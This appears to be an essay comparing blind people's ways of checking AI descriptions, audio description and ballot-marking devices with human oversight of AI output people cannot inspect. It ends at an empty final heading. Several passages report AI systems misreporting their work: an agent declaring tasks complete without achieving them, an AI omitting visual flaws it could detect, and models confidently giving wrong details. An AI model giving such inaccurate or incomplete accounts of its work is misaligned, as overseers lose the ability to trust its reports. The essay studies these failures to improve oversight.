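# Blind Users' Verification of AI-Made Changes as a Model for Overseeing AI Output That Cannot Be Directly Inspected

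## What it means to check work one cannot see

A blind office worker asks an AI assistant to shorten a letter, move a table to the second page and correct a date. The assistant returns the edited file with three sentences about what it changed. The worker cannot glance at the page to see whether the table now runs off the edge. She can have software read the file aloud, question the assistant, or ask somebody else to look. But if the letter is due in ten minutes, she will probably rely mostly on the assistant's account when deciding whether to send it.

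Blind people made decisions of this kind long before AI, with help from relatives, colleagues and volunteers. People who supervise AI systems now make them too, relying on summaries, because the systems produce more work than anyone can read, or work that few readers could judge. Whether these supervisors can learn from blind users depends on how similar the two situations are.

*Native Speakers* (Lamb, 2026) describes blind technologists Lamb met through his work with the American Council of the Blind. One talks to an AI during his commute and arrives with a finished document, built entirely through dialogue. Another built an accessibility tool with an AI that gave him feedback at every step, but when he demonstrated the tool for GitHub, the code-hosting company, a sighted colleague told him that the bottom half of the letters was missing on screen. Lamb writes that the AI had that visual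 information all along and never mentioned it. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because the listener has nothing to question.

### How a screen reader presents a page

A screen reader is software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille, one element at a time. The main difficulty is that a listener must move through the screen step by step, while a sighted reader takes in its whole layout almost at once. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, compares this to an automated telephone menu, where callers never hear all the options together. The software's cursor can also rest on only one line at a time, according to the Accessibility Developer Guide. Speed is a smaller difficulty, because experienced listeners often set the voice to 300 words a minute or more, according to WebAIM's guide *Designing for Screen Reader Compatibility*.

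Skilled users move through a page by its structure instead of listening from top to bottom. The software announces headings and their level, so a listener can jump from one to the next. In a table, she can move between cells and hear the row or column heading, provided the author has marked up the table properly. She can also have a doubtful word spelled out. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 67.8% of the 1,780 respondents said that they go through the headings first on a long page, and only 9.7% start by reading the page through. WebAIM did not control the sample, and more than half of respondents rated themselves advanced users, so beginners may well behave differently. Most of these listeners get their overview from headings supplied by the page's author, and an AI that has rewritten the document may have rewritten the headings as well.

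Checking a change takes more work than reading. A 6,000-word report takes twenty minutes to hear at 300 words a minute, and one hearing does not reveal what has changed unless the listener remembers the earlier version or plays that too. Blind participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) described a similar burden with technical advice from AI. They carried out each instruction, listened to the screen reader's response and often retraced their steps to make sure nothing had broken. One participant repeated the steps for a screen-reader setting two or three times, thinking they had missed something, before concluding that the advice was wrong. Tasks that take sighted users seconds could take blind users minutes or longer.

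Screen reader users miss some of a page's content unless someone describes it in words. Alternative text, or alt text, is a written description attached to an image, which the screen reader speaks in the image's place. If an image has no alt text, the screen reader's usual setting is to skip it silently. Audio description serves a similar purpose for video. W3C, the body that sets web standards, defines it in *Understanding SC 1.2.5 Audio Description (Prerecorded) (Level AA)* as narration added to the soundtrack to convey important visual details, normally during pauses in dialogue.

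A change summary is a short account of what differs between an earlier and a later version. It is harder to write than alt text because the writer has to get both versions right and then judge which differences are worth a listener's time. *StateScribe* (2026) presents a tool that tells blind people what has changed in a place they revisit. The tool's instructions to the language model that writes the summaries include "Never invent changes," which guards against false additions but not omissions. The instructions for its live scene descriptions, which feed into the summaries, also tell the model not to mention uncertainty or image quality. This is presumably because short sentences are easier to listen to, but a listener who isn't told that the camera had a poor view loses a cue about where to check.

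These accounts are now routine. In WebAIM's survey, 60.1% of respondents said they commonly use AI to produce image descriptions or alt text, and 37.1% to summarise web pages or documents.

### Maker, describer and overseer

Checking work one cannot see involves three roles. The maker produces or changes the work. The describer tells somebody what the work contains or what changed in it. The overseer must accept, reject or correct it. Direct inspection means examining the work itself, without relying on anyone's account of it. The describer matters to the extent that the overseer cannot inspect the work directly.

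In the letter case, the worker is the overseer and the assistant is both maker and describer. This is called self-grading when one model makes the work and also describes or judges it. If the worker sends the file to a sighted colleague and asks how it looks, the colleague becomes a second describer and provides an independent check, meaning one whose errors do not come from the same source as those of the maker or the first describer. A second AI app might or might not provide an independent check.

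The roles need little adjustment to fit AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating software. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug gets back changed code and a work report, the agent's own account of what it did, checked and achieved. The report can be wrong even about whether the task was done. *Morae* (2025) studied blind and low-vision people using agents that operate web pages, and its scheme for classifying outcomes needed a category for tasks that the agent had declared complete without achieving what the user wanted.

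Sighted programmers can read the code for now, but proposals for making supervision easier tend to make them rely more on the agent's description of its work. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that coding agents should supply whatever makes their work easiest to check. For a program that processes data, this might be a file summarising the key steps, such as how the program handles missing values. For a web page, it would be the displayed page itself, so that a person can judge the design at a glance. Of the two, only the page lets a person inspect the result directly. The paper also asks how much communication users can bear before it harms their judgement, a problem familiar to anyone who has listened to a verbose AI answer on a screen reader.

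In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its operation or output requires it, to reduce risk. To intervene, they write, a person needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can leave people responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so. The letter writer has plenty of control, since nothing goes out until she sends it, but she has difficulty monitoring the AI's work.

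### Missing sense, missing expertise, missing time

An overseer may be unable to inspect work because she lacks the time, the relevant knowledge, or a sense such as sight. These obstacles call for different remedies, and much of the comparison between blind users and AI overseers depends on distinguishing them.

When an overseer lacks a sense, the information exists and she would understand it if it reached her. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) uses its title phrase for the mismatch between the form in which a system presents its inputs and explanations and the senses a user has available. Touch or hearing can confirm some parts of an image description, but colour is hard to check without sight. Context also matters, since a blind person can verify what is in the background of a photograph taken in her own home but not of one taken outdoors.

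The letter writer also knows what the letter should say, who will read it and which date is correct, which can help her catch errors. One of the 19 blind and low-vision people interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) caught a wrong measurement from prior knowledge of the subject, with no warning from the system. There are usually other ways to check, too. The 26 blind people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) tested their tools in familiar, low-risk settings, used non-visual skills, brought in sighted people selectively and compared one app or device with another. Almost any sighted person can tell the letter writer whether the table runs off the page.

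Both advantages are limited. Dey and colleagues point out that people often turn to AI when they have no other way to cross-check, so they have the least information for judging its output independently when that judgement matters most.

Lacking the expertise to judge an answer is a different problem from being unable to see what it describes. Charli-Jo (2026), a blind writer who has worked in assistive technology for four decades, gives perhaps the clearest account of the difference in *An Answer-Shaped Object*. When she asks a language model to describe the view from the Eiffel Tower, she cannot see the view, but she knows what such a description is worth and how to use it. She then imagines asking how to help a depressed husband. She could take in every word of the answer, but she is neither a therapist nor a psychiatrist, so the advice could be wrong in ways she cannot detect, and its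 fluency makes matters worse. Neither better access to the text nor help from a sighted passer-by would solve this problem.

Time is the constraint on reviewers that has tightened most visibly in AI development. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of those companies' new code, and an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says that he barely looks at raw code any more. Such a reviewer has the eyesight and training to inspect any given file, but can't inspect them all. Speed is also a problem. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, notes that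 agents act quickly across many connected systems, so a small mistake can spread. Reconstructing events afterwards gives an overseer more time to think, but by then the agent may have deleted the files.

More than one reason can also apply at once. The blind letter writer cannot check the table's position because she cannot see it. She could check the wording by listening to the whole letter, but she mostly lacks the time. A manager who oversees AI research may lack both time and expertise.

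A sighted overseer with full access is not a gold standard, because being able to see the work helps less than it seems to if the overseer does not know where to look. In the controlled study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without any outward sign. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people missed small but consequential errors when they reviewed a detailed display of an agent's steps.

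The two situations probably differ most in whether the checker has an independent second source. A blind person who doubts an app can ask her sister, whose mistakes have little to do with the app's. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says there is no choice but to ask another instance of Astra, an OpenAI model, to read what the first one wrote. Two instances of one model are likely to go wrong on the same cases, in which case their agreement proves little. If the overseer also doesn't know enough to judge the work himself, he has neither of the things that make the blind user's position manageable.

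### Scalable oversight

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for both the general problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided and the methods for doing so. Bodkin and colleagues set out the two standard definitions. In 2016, Dario Amodei and co-authors described the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training AI. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and co-authors described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The overseer mainly lacks time in the first definition and expertise in the second. Neither mentions a missing sense, which may be one reason why research on scalable oversight and research on accessibility are seldom connected. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation of AI behaviour among the practical challenges that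 motivate the field. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, use the name "amplified oversight" for the same line of work, which uses AI to strengthen the human overseer. In the terms used above, that often means supplying one or more better describers. Bodkin and colleagues see progress in limited settings but know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses a scalable oversight protocol in production.

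### Who has drawn the comparison

*AI and Accessibility* (2019) observed that many people with disabilities, such as blind users of computer vision, have to rely on AI output that they cannot verify.

*Playing telephone with generative models* (Elavsky and Bearfield, 2025) is the closest published statement of the full comparison. It coins the term "verification disability" for situations where a model gives people no adequate way to test its output. The term draws on the social model of disability, which attributes disability to barriers in the environment rather than to a person's body. On that view, a sighted person who cannot check a model's output is disabled in the same sense as a blind person, and Elavsky and Bearfield explicitly apply their argument to anyone in that position. They also describe "compelled reliance", where a user has no reasonable alternative to trusting the model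 entirely. They reason that if a model is mostly right, someone who always distrusts it will do worse overall than someone who always trusts it. Trust is therefore the sensible policy, but it leaves the user exposed when the model is wrong.

To illustrate their concept, Elavsky and Bearfield had one chat session describe a chart of money lost to theft in the United States, had a fresh session draw a chart from the description, and repeated the cycle. The original chart gave wage theft as more than $19 billion, but ChatGPT's version gave it as exactly $19.1 billion. Claude's last version put robbery at $0.5 billion, while the source had $0.34 billion. Nobody who received only the later description could have known about these changes. Elavsky and Bearfield used a single chart and set out to provoke failures, so the exercise doesn't show how often such errors occur. They also argue that their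 concept applies more widely, but they didn't test this.

In *Position*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) collect 778 examples of assistance tasks from 417 publications and argue that developers build agents on a "verification assumption", the belief that users can quickly audit what an agent produces. This assumption often fails for blind users, and errors go unnoticed. The paper calls blind assistance a critical stress test for AI agents. However, it aims to bring ideas from AI alignment into accessibility and does not ask whether blind people's ways of checking would work for other overseers.

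Not everyone would accept the parallel. Choudhury writes that users without sensory disabilities can always examine the input to judge whether a model is reliable. That is plausible for a photograph of a kitchen, but much less so for a week of code from several hundred agents. Selsam's remark suggests that some of the people best placed to look have largely stopped looking.

Lamb instead compares the AI itself to the blind user. Neither an agent nor a screen-reader user can see an interface, so both need software to describe in words what it is and what it can do. He is writing about how to build software and does not address how anyone should check an agent's work. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether blind users' methods transfer to checking AI output. Such a test could involve teaching their checking routines to sighted reviewers of AI-written code and counting how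 many more defects the reviewers catch.

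## Audio description and accessible voting

Blind film audiences and blind voters have depended on describers for decades, and both audio description and accessible voting have written rules about what the describer must do. A film describer has little reason to mislead anyone, and a poor description makes the listener miss part of the story. Election officials have to plan for a worse problem, in which a voting machine reads one candidate's name aloud and prints another's.

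### Who writes an audio description

The describer usually starts work after the film-makers have finished. The Described and Captioned Media Program (DCMP) lends described and captioned educational videos to American schools. Its *Description Key* divides the work between a describer, who writes and edits the script, and a voicer, who records it. DCMP suggests that describers prepare by playing the soundtrack without the picture and noting where they lose track. A sighted person can learn roughly what the audience will miss this way, then look at the picture to supply it.

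The maker and the describer are different people, and the describer inspects the film directly. Many organisations hire outside describers, according to BATI-ITAO's *Description of visual information*, part of a web accessibility course. But a document on the website of the FCC, the US communications regulator, states that content creators keep final authority over the description, as they do over the rest of their work. A studio could remove a detail it found unflattering, and a blind viewer would have no way of knowing.

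Published rules offer some protection. W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines require audio description for prerecorded video at the middle of their three levels, but they govern whether a description must exist more than how good it is. On quality, the University of Washington's *Are there standards or guidelines for providing audio description?* explains that the United States has no official standard, so describers rely on practices that broadcasters and advocacy groups have written down. Spain does have a standard, UNE 153020, which *Audio Description Guidelines* (Torre López, 2023) compares with Netflix's rules.

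DCMP and the American Foundation for the Blind began developing their description guidelines in 2006 with a literature search. A panel of experts cut the resulting list of 204 recommended practices to 63. In spring 2008 the two organizations asked the public to comment on each practice and rank its importance, and the panel met again that July to adopt the final text. A listener who knows the guidelines can expect, for example, that a character's name will stay the same throughout. Sighted viewers can use them to judge whether a description is fair.

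### Describing without interpreting

The first rule in DCMP's *Audio Description Tip Sheet* is "Describe what you see." Describers should describe without opinion or censorship, and report an expressive gesture without naming the emotion behind it. For example, a describer would say that a woman clenches her fists and let the listener decide from the woman's voice whether she is angry or frightened. Describers should also not state how much time has passed between scenes without objective evidence.

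The rule helps someone who cannot see the work because she can compare an observation with what else she knows, whereas she can only accept or reject a verdict. If an AI assistant tells the letter writer that it has tidied the layout, she has almost nothing to check, but if it tells her that the table now starts at the top of page two, she can have her screen reader go there.

DCMP does allow exceptions. Describers may summarise a rapid series of images, and with young children they sometimes have to say outright that a scene is a flashback. Choosing what to mention also takes judgement, even when the wording is neutral. DCMP quotes a researcher, Piety, who called the describer "a gatekeeper of information" whose selection is final. A11y Canada's draft *Audio Description Guidelines* call describing what one observes the most basic requirement, but add that people routinely ignore it.

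### What the pauses leave out

Describers normally speak only in the gaps between lines of dialogue, so they leave out most of what is on the screen. DCMP tells them to concentrate on what is most significant and least obvious from the soundtrack, and to add detail if time permits. Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5* also prioritizes plot-critical information and reminds describers to be mindful of time. Some gaps are so short that a description would distract more than it helped. DCMP concedes that listeners never receive some of the information they need for full comprehension.

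The omissions are easier to accept because they follow a pattern. A listener can expect to hear about a knife on the table if a character uses it later, but not about the wallpaper. The describer can select details this way because they have seen the whole film and know which objects will matter. Somebody summarising changes to a budget or a program lacks that advantage, because the importance of a change may depend on what the reader does next.

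When the natural pauses in a recorded video are too short, a describer can use expanded description, which pauses the video while the voicer says more. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines require this in such cases at their strictest level. DCMP prefers to place the longer passage before the scene it describes, so that blind students get the information at about the same time as their classmates. Live events cannot be paused, so their description is limited to what fits in the time available.

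### What a blind reviewer can catch

A blind person reviewing a finished audio description can catch many problems by ear. She can notice when the narrator mispronounces a name or talks over an important line, when a loud bang goes unexplained, or when the describer places two characters in a kitchen but the soundtrack is full of traffic. She can probably judge better than a sighted colleague whether a scene makes sense without the picture, because the colleague fills gaps from the screen without noticing.

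A blind reviewer cannot tell that a coat was green when the describer called it blue, and she won't notice that the description left out a silent figure crossing the background unless something later in the story depends on it. Only a sighted reviewer watching the film can catch those errors, so the two do different jobs. Netflix's *2022 ESG Report* mentions quality controllers, co-author/editors and focus groups with local organisations. Netflix's *Missing AD* explains the company's error code for a required description that is entirely absent, which is by far the easiest fault to detect.

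AI drafting makes the sighted reviewer more important. 3Play Media, a company that sells audio description, recommends having AI tools create the description and people perfect it "so everything sounds smooth." A reviewer could make the script smooth without looking at the video. The audience would then hear the AI's factual mistakes in a script they had less reason to doubt because it was fluent.

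### Marking and checking a ballot by ear

A blind viewer who doubts an audio description can ask almost anyone who has seen the film, but a blind voter who asks someone to read her ballot gives up its secrecy. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 therefore entitles blind Americans to vote with the same privacy and independence as everyone else, and requires every polling place to have at least one accessible voting system.

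An accessible voting machine is often a ballot-marking device. The voter makes selections through an electronic interface and receives a paper record to check before casting it, according to Verified Voting, an election-technology group. A blind voter hears the contests through headphones and answers with keys she can tell apart by touch. She then takes the printed sheet to a scanner, which counts it. Some places give the devices to all voters. Georgia did so for in-person voting when it replaced its paperless machines under a court order, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *No Simple Answers* (2022).

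The Center for Civic Design's *Designing Usable Audio for Voting Systems* (2023) collects good practice for audio ballots. The Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* (2021), usually known as VVSG 2.0, set out federal requirements. The audio must give the number of candidates in each contest, which a sighted voter can see at a glance. The commission also warns manufacturers that "is selected" and "de-selected" sound alike at high speed. Before printing, voters must be able to review all their choices, including any contests they left blank.

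That review doesn't show that the printed ballot is correct. Suppose a voter chooses Smith on a machine infected with malicious software. The machine says "Smith" during the review but prints "Jones." A sighted voter could discover this by reading the sheet. If a blind voter asks the same machine to read the sheet aloud, the software can say "Smith" again. An ordinary programming fault could have the same effect if it affected both printing and reading. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, by Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, points out that the paper trail itself would be wrong, so a later recount would not help.

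The Election Assistance Commission's VVSG 2.0 addresses part of this problem. When a voter has used audio to make her choices, the system must read back the paper record rather than the selections stored in its memory. She must be able to check the paper with the same access features she used to mark it. However, manufacturers may still put the printer and the reader in one machine, where malicious software could control both.

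### Software independence

The wider principle behind these rules is software independence, which means that an undetected fault in a voting system's software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result. The Election Assistance Commission reasons that software is so difficult to test that an audit must not depend on the software being correct. Its earlier guidelines allowed software independence but did not require it, according to the commission's *VVSG Comparison* (2025). VVSG 2.0 requires it for every system, which excludes machines that keep votes only in electronic memory.

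Manufacturers can comply in two ways. A cryptographic system gives each voter evidence that it recorded her choices correctly and counted them, without revealing how she voted. The far more common method is a paper record that the voter can check. The paper must show her choices in readable form even if the scanner counts a barcode, and the machine must not be able to change it undetectably after she has verified it. The system must also produce records that let outside auditors do their own count, even if someone has compromised the software.

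A paper ballot reveals a wrongly recorded vote only if someone checks it. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) argue in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that paper ballots provide no assurance unless they accurately record the votes that voters expressed. Only the voter knows how she meant to vote, so auditors cannot make this check for her. A blind voter needs more software to make it. Diane Golden, who advises the commission on its technical guidelines and has a disability herself, told Democracy Docket in *Trump’s EAC firings threaten access for voters with disabilities, experts warn*, "I have to trust technology to have a voter-verified paper ballot."

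The guidelines are voluntary, and few machines in use meet them yet. Five more systems were in testing in December 2025, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In 2026 Democracy Docket reported that only two manufacturers had certification under the latest guidelines, and that an update, VVSG 2.1, had stalled after President Trump fired the commission's three remaining members. The commission had been working on how disabled voters can verify paper records of their votes, among other issues, as part of that update.

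### How often voters notice an altered ballot

Bernhard and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on whether voters notice when a machine changes their printed ballots. In 2019 they set up a mock polling place in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and recruited 241 people to try what they called a new type of voting machine. Participants voted in 13 races from the city's 2018 ballot. The review screen showed their choices correctly, but the machine changed one randomly chosen race on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds and who told a poll worker that something was wrong. The results varied greatly with what the poll workers did.

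| What voters saw or heard | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 91 | 39.7% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| A reminder at check-in | 30 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| After printing: the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| After printing: have you reviewed each selection? | 31 | 38.7% | 12.9% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the "official record" reminder | 13 | 100% | 38.5% |
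| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the "have you reviewed" question | 21 | 95.2% | 85.7% |

Nearly everyone who heard that the paper was the official record looked at it, but most still missed the change. The list seems to have helped because it gave people something to compare the paper with, though these groups were small. The researchers had chosen the candidates on the list at random, and voters may also have checked more carefully because the names were unfamiliar. Among participants who voted exactly as the list directed, 73% reported the error.

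Five of the 44 people who mentioned a change in the exit survey thought they might have caused it themselves. Another participant, asked whether they had reviewed the printout, replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

Voters in a real election did no better. Appel reports in *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* that Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks watched people vote and found that half never inspected the printed card. The others spent an average of 3.9 seconds inspecting it, though it covered 18 contests.

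People can verify ballots much better when they try. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, had 108 people vote on a machine that displayed their true choices but altered some on paper. They found that voters mostly can verify a ballot but mostly don't. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required participants to compare the printout with the list they had voted from. Participants made 4 errors in 1,440 contests, an accuracy of 99.7%. That figure counts each contest separately, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of voters who caught a change in Ann Arbor, but it suggests that sighted voters miss changes mainly because they make too little effort or have nothing to check against.

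A low detection rate also makes faulty machines harder for officials to identify, because they learn of faults through voters' complaints. Bernhard and colleagues show this with a simple model. Suppose *n* people vote and the winner's margin is a fraction *m* of the votes. An attacker must change at least *nm*/2 ballots to reverse the result, since each switched vote narrows the gap by two. If voters catch and correct a fraction *d* of the misprints, the attacker must misprint *nm*/(2(1 − *d*)) ballots, and the share of all voters who complain is *md*/(2(1 − *d*)). With a margin of half a percent and the 6.6% detection rate, fewer than one voter in 5,000 complains, which officials could easily attribute to human error. With an 86% detection rate, one voter in 67 complains.

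None of these experiments measured how well blind voters check a ballot by ear. Bernhard and colleagues call for research on voters with disabilities and expect impaired vision to make errors harder to catch. Blind voters might do better than that, because a voter who has the whole sheet read aloud hears every contest, while most sighted voters don't get through them all in four seconds. She could also compare what she hears with a list in braille. But this check works only if the reader says what is actually printed on the sheet.

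### Reading the paper with a second machine

The Australian state of Victoria tried a second machine in its 2014 election. *vVote* (Culnane, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) describes the system, which used the cryptographic approach and took 1,121 votes. Each voter received a list of candidates in random order and an encrypted copy of that order. She entered her preferences on a tablet, which printed them on a separate slip, and she shredded the list before leaving. The slip alone did not reveal her vote, so she could take it home and check that it appeared on a public website.

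A blind voter made her choices on the same kind of tablet, using spoken prompts and a touch screen laid out like a telephone keypad. To check the printout, she could take her list and slip to another tablet in the polling place, which scanned both and read her vote back. She needed privacy only to mark the ballot and hear it read back. A sighted person could help her with every other check, because none of them showed how she had voted.

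The method works only if at least one other machine in the room reads the ballot accurately. Culnane and colleagues acknowledge this, and call reliance on a second device in the same polling place far from ideal. If both tablets run the same software, a single fault or attack could affect both. Culnane and colleagues considered letting voters bring their own devices, but a phone that reads a ballot can also record it, and the recording could reveal the owner's vote to someone else. Bernhard and colleagues are more willing to let voters bring text-to-speech devices, though they also suggest that officials provide separate readers with no network connection. Having officials provide the readers seems better, because it preserves secrecy and keeps the reader separate from the machine that printed the ballot.

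The designers of the Victorian system had hoped that sighted voters would provide a further safeguard. If voters check a random fraction *r* of ballots and somebody has altered *F* ballots, the chance that every alteration escapes notice is (1 − *r*)^*F*. With 1% checked and 300 altered, that is about 5%, assuming that the people who check don't miss anything. Blind voters who never check share this protection as long as the machine can't tell them apart from other voters. But a machine running an audio session can tell them apart, so it could alter only those ballots, and *r* would then be the share of audio voters who checked their own.

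Victoria did not offer the system to non-disabled voters within the state, so most of the sighted voters who were expected to check printouts never used it. Culnane and colleagues thought that the few eligible voters who could read their own printouts might still deter an attack, and that wider use would help. Bernhard and colleagues instead prefer hand-marked paper for most voters, because it leaves an attacker far fewer machine-printed ballots to alter. They calculate that if an attacker overturned a half-percent margin in Maryland, where 1.8% of voters used the devices, a detection rate of only 6.7% would lead 1% of device users to complain. Their proposal protects the election result, but it makes blind voters a larger share of the people using the machines, with fewer sighted voters to notice a fault that affects them all.

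Officials can also check the machines. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, argues that reasonable auditing procedures can give officials confidence in their machines while keeping voting accessible. One such procedure is to enter known votes and compare them with the printout. Bernhard and colleagues answer that testing before or during an election cannot reliably rule out misprinting. A separate device that reads ballots aloud is easier to test because that is all it has to do. A sighted official can feed it sample ballots and listen for mistakes without learning how anyone voted.

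## Interviews, surveys and error tests with blind users of AI

Blind people who use AI to read labels, letters and photographs have no one like an election official to test it for them, so they mostly test it themselves with whatever they have at home. Researchers have interviewed them at length about how they do this, and a few have counted the errors they catch, with less encouraging results than the interviews.

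### How much people rely on AI descriptions

The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 American adults, with and without disabilities, in 2025. *AI and Its Use as Assistive Technology for People with Disabilities* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) analysed the answers of the 622 who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision. In that group, 51% used such tools every day, 93% used AI to read text, and 76% used it to find out things like what is in a can.

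Most users thought the descriptions were good. Disabled users were more likely than non-disabled users to call them "mostly accurate" (59% versus 52%), even though many of them could not check the descriptions against the pictures. Blind users may be missing errors, or they may have learned which tasks the tools do well.

Blind and low-vision users were also more likely to say that an AI mistake had hurt them (21%, compared with 9% of sighted users). They use the tools far more often, which probably explains part of the gap. One respondent used AI to complete tax forms and would have filed serious errors if they hadn't checked with a human. Another asked how to apply a cream and got an instruction to chew four tablets twice a day. Both caught the mistake, so the 21% seems to include near misses, but it leaves out any mistake that the user never discovered.

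People can also like a tool more than they trust it. In the diary study *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), participants' ratings of an AI description app averaged 4.15 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.75 for trust across 48 entries.

### The everyday checks

The main interview studies date from 2023 and 2024. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed their 26 participants in autumn 2023, when all of them used Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for reading text and recognising objects. Only seven used Be My AI, which answers questions about a photo with an OpenAI model. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind people in early 2024, and Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday Uncertainty*, interviewed 20 between April and September 2024. The models behind these apps have improved greatly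 since, so the interviewees' complaints about particular errors are partly out of date, but their ways of checking depend much less on the model.

**Touch and the other senses.** An app identified a packet as possibly an ice pop, but one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees could tell from the feel of the cellophane that it was corn on the cob. Another can often tell tinned beans from tinned tomatoes by shaking the can. In *Say It My Way* (2026), some participants confirmed where an object was by walking over and touching it. Touch is an independent check because glare and bad camera angles don't affect it, but it doesn't help with a photograph on a screen or with two products in identical packaging.

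People who often listen to scanned text learn its typical mistakes. One interviewee automatically corrects web addresses that end in "dot corn", because the software confuses "m" with "rn". This knowledge works best on errors that sound wrong. Another interviewee heard that some paperwork was due on October 1st, which was believable, but the date on the page was 10/01, meaning January 10th.

Some people test the app with known-answer questions, which are questions they already know the answer to. One interviewee tried Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. *Everyday Uncertainty* reports that its blind co-author tried something similar with a radiator's control panel, switching buttons on and off to see whether Be My AI would notice. He didn't learn that the app had been getting details wrong, such as calling an unlit power button green, until he checked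 with his partner. He knew which buttons he had pressed but couldn't see what the panel showed, so he knew only part of the answer.

Some blind users check an AI's answer by taking another photo or repeating the question. One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the app if it answers "bottle" three times. Some of Adnin and Das's interviewees repeated a question later or in a new chat. A new angle can remove glare or bring a hidden label into view, but the same model interprets every photo, so this method misses any mistake the model makes from all angles. Asking again about the same photo is a weaker check because it gives the model no new visual information.

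Blind users can check an AI's output against a second app, but a different kind of source is better. Two apps gave one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees conflicting descriptions of a room, one mentioning a clock and the other a hat. The disagreement was a useful warning, but the interviewee could not tell from it which app was right, if either was. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees scans the barcode on a can first and then checks whether the AI's description matches. A school employee who had asked Be My AI for their office extension called the number to check it and reached the school counsellor instead.

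Some blind users check an AI's description by asking it further questions. Adnin and Das showed interviewees a photo of a man with a dog, which Be My AI described as a Rottweiler and a guide dog. One man asked whether it was sure about the breed and got a confident reply. He learned more when he asked it to prove that the animal was a guide dog, because it acknowledged that it had assumed so from the man's white cane. Challenging an answer is less reliable, since the user can't tell which answer is right from whether the app changes it. When one of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees questioned the colour of a shirt, an app changed "red" to "maroon", while another app went on calling a white cane a hiking pole after the cane's owner corrected it.

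Blind users ask a sighted person casually when little depends on the answer. One interviewee, for example, checks the colour of a shirt with whoever is giving them a lift. They seek sighted help more deliberately for medicines, money and important documents. Sighted people make mistakes too. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees described an agent from Aira, a paid service that provides trained sighted helpers, agreeing with an AI that a person's hands were on a braille book when the object looked more like a sheet of candy buttons.

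Privacy is another obstacle to checking AI output with a person's help. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 60% of users said they would prefer AI to a human for reading sensitive material, provided the tool did not save or share the images. Many people therefore have a reason not to ask another person for help with the documents in which an error could do the most harm.

Most of these checks also assume that the user still has time to act on the result. Sakib and colleagues point out that a user can't check an AI agent's scheduling decision by taking three photos of it, and that calling a volunteer doesn't help once the agent has sent the message or confirmed the purchase.

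### When people decide to check

Nobody checks everything. Adnin and Das identify four factors that decide whether a blind user checks an answer:

- **Context:** people check more when they will use the answer for health, money, work or something public than when it is for private use.
- **Stakes:** within one context, some details matter more. A cook will check a food label for allergens but may not bother about the heating time.
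- **Verifiability:** people check more when checking is easy. A sighted user can compare a description with the picture at once, while a blind user may have to find somebody to ask.
- **Believability:** people often skip the check when nothing in the answer seems odd.

These factors can conflict. A blind user may check an answer that sounds right when the stakes are high, or accept one that sounds slightly wrong when no sighted help is available.

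Believability is the least dependable of the four because a detailed, fluent answer is easy to believe whether or not it is true. Even the more sceptical of Adnin and Das's interviewees tended to trust Be My AI, partly because its descriptions were so detailed. One interviewee stopped checking facts when a chatbot cited its sources, although Adnin and Das note that other researchers have found that such citations are often inaccurate.

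The people Dey and colleagues interviewed kept consequential tasks for humans. This works only if a person can tell in advance which tasks will be consequential, which is harder than it sounds. Dey and colleagues also worry that people will carry trust earned on trivial tasks over to serious ones.

### Counting the errors people catch

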